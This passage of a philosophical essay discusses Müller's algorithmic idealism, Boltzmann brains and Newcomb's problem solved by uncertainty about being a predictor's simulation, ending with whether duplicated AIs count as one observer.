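*Law without law* (Müller, 2017) does not assume that an external world exists. An observer's state at a moment, including its memories and current observations, is a finite string of bits. The chance $P(y \mid x)$ that state $y$ follows state $x$ comes from algorithmic probability, so states that are easier to describe given $x$ are more likely to come next. Müller means this as an objective chance rather than a belief. For example, an insect walking towards the edge of a table has a high chance of falling next even if it can't form beliefs.

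Müller proves that such observers will typically seem to live in a world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. Simple regularities in the past tend to persist because their continuation is easy to describe.

On this view, the agent is the pattern, and each room contains an instance of it. Until the copies see different things, there is no fact about which one the agent is, so a copy that asks which room it is in is making a mistake. What the agent will see next depends only on its state, so building a second copy doesn't by itself double its chance of finding that the coin landed tails.

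Müller applies this to Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance from random motions of matter and have false memories. Some cosmological models predict vastly more of them than of ordinary brains. If we counted observers equally, we should expect to be Boltzmann brains and to see our surroundings dissolve. Müller argues that we should instead expect ordinary life to continue, however many Boltzmann brains there are. He also concludes that switching off a simulation doesn't generally end the lives of those inside it.

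Nobody can check these claims from outside, because the simulated patient would report having woken up whether or not the theory was true. Müller argues that success in ordinary physics would make the theory more credible in exotic cases, but so far that success is mostly hoped for. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), in a revised version, calls the approach an active research programme and not a settled solution. It also withdraws claims about personal identity made in the earlier version, because they didn't follow from the theory's postulates.

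Müller's $P$ is an infinite collection of distributions that agree only in the long run. This is a weakness in the coin case, because a copy about to open its door has to predict a single observation, and the distributions may give it different probabilities. The theory also denies that agents are fundamentally parts of a world. An embedded agent that accepted this would no longer face the question of which copy it is, but it would have given up the view of itself as part of a world, which is what raised the question.

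### Copies made by a predictor

An agent may have copies that nobody told it about. Someone who wants to predict it accurately might run its program, and the simulated agent would then face what looked like the same choice as the original.

Neal answers Newcomb's problem by treating the participant as unsure which copy she is. She can take one or both of two boxes. One holds \$1,000. The other holds \$1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor foresaw that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The usual argument for taking both is that the predictor has already filled the boxes. But if the predictor worked by simulating the participant, she can't tell whether she is the real one or the simulation. There is one of each, so self-sampling and self-indication both give her a 1/2 chance of being simulated. If she is, taking one box causes the real participant to find \$1,000,000. If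 she isn't, it costs her \$1,000. On average, taking one box gains the real participant \$499,500, even by the standards of causal decision theory.

As with the coupon, this depends on whether the copies care about each other. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a participant who cares only about her own fate. If she is the simulation, she will probably cease to exist soon after deciding, and the money will never reach her. So she might decide as if she were certainly real, and take both boxes.

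Another question in the paper is whether an AI and its duplicate, running on two computers in identical artificial environments, would be two conscious beings or only one. Every rule that counts observers depends on the answer. If they are one, the two copies in the tails world are a single observer until something different happens in their rooms, and even a thirder should assign heads a probability of 1/2 on waking.
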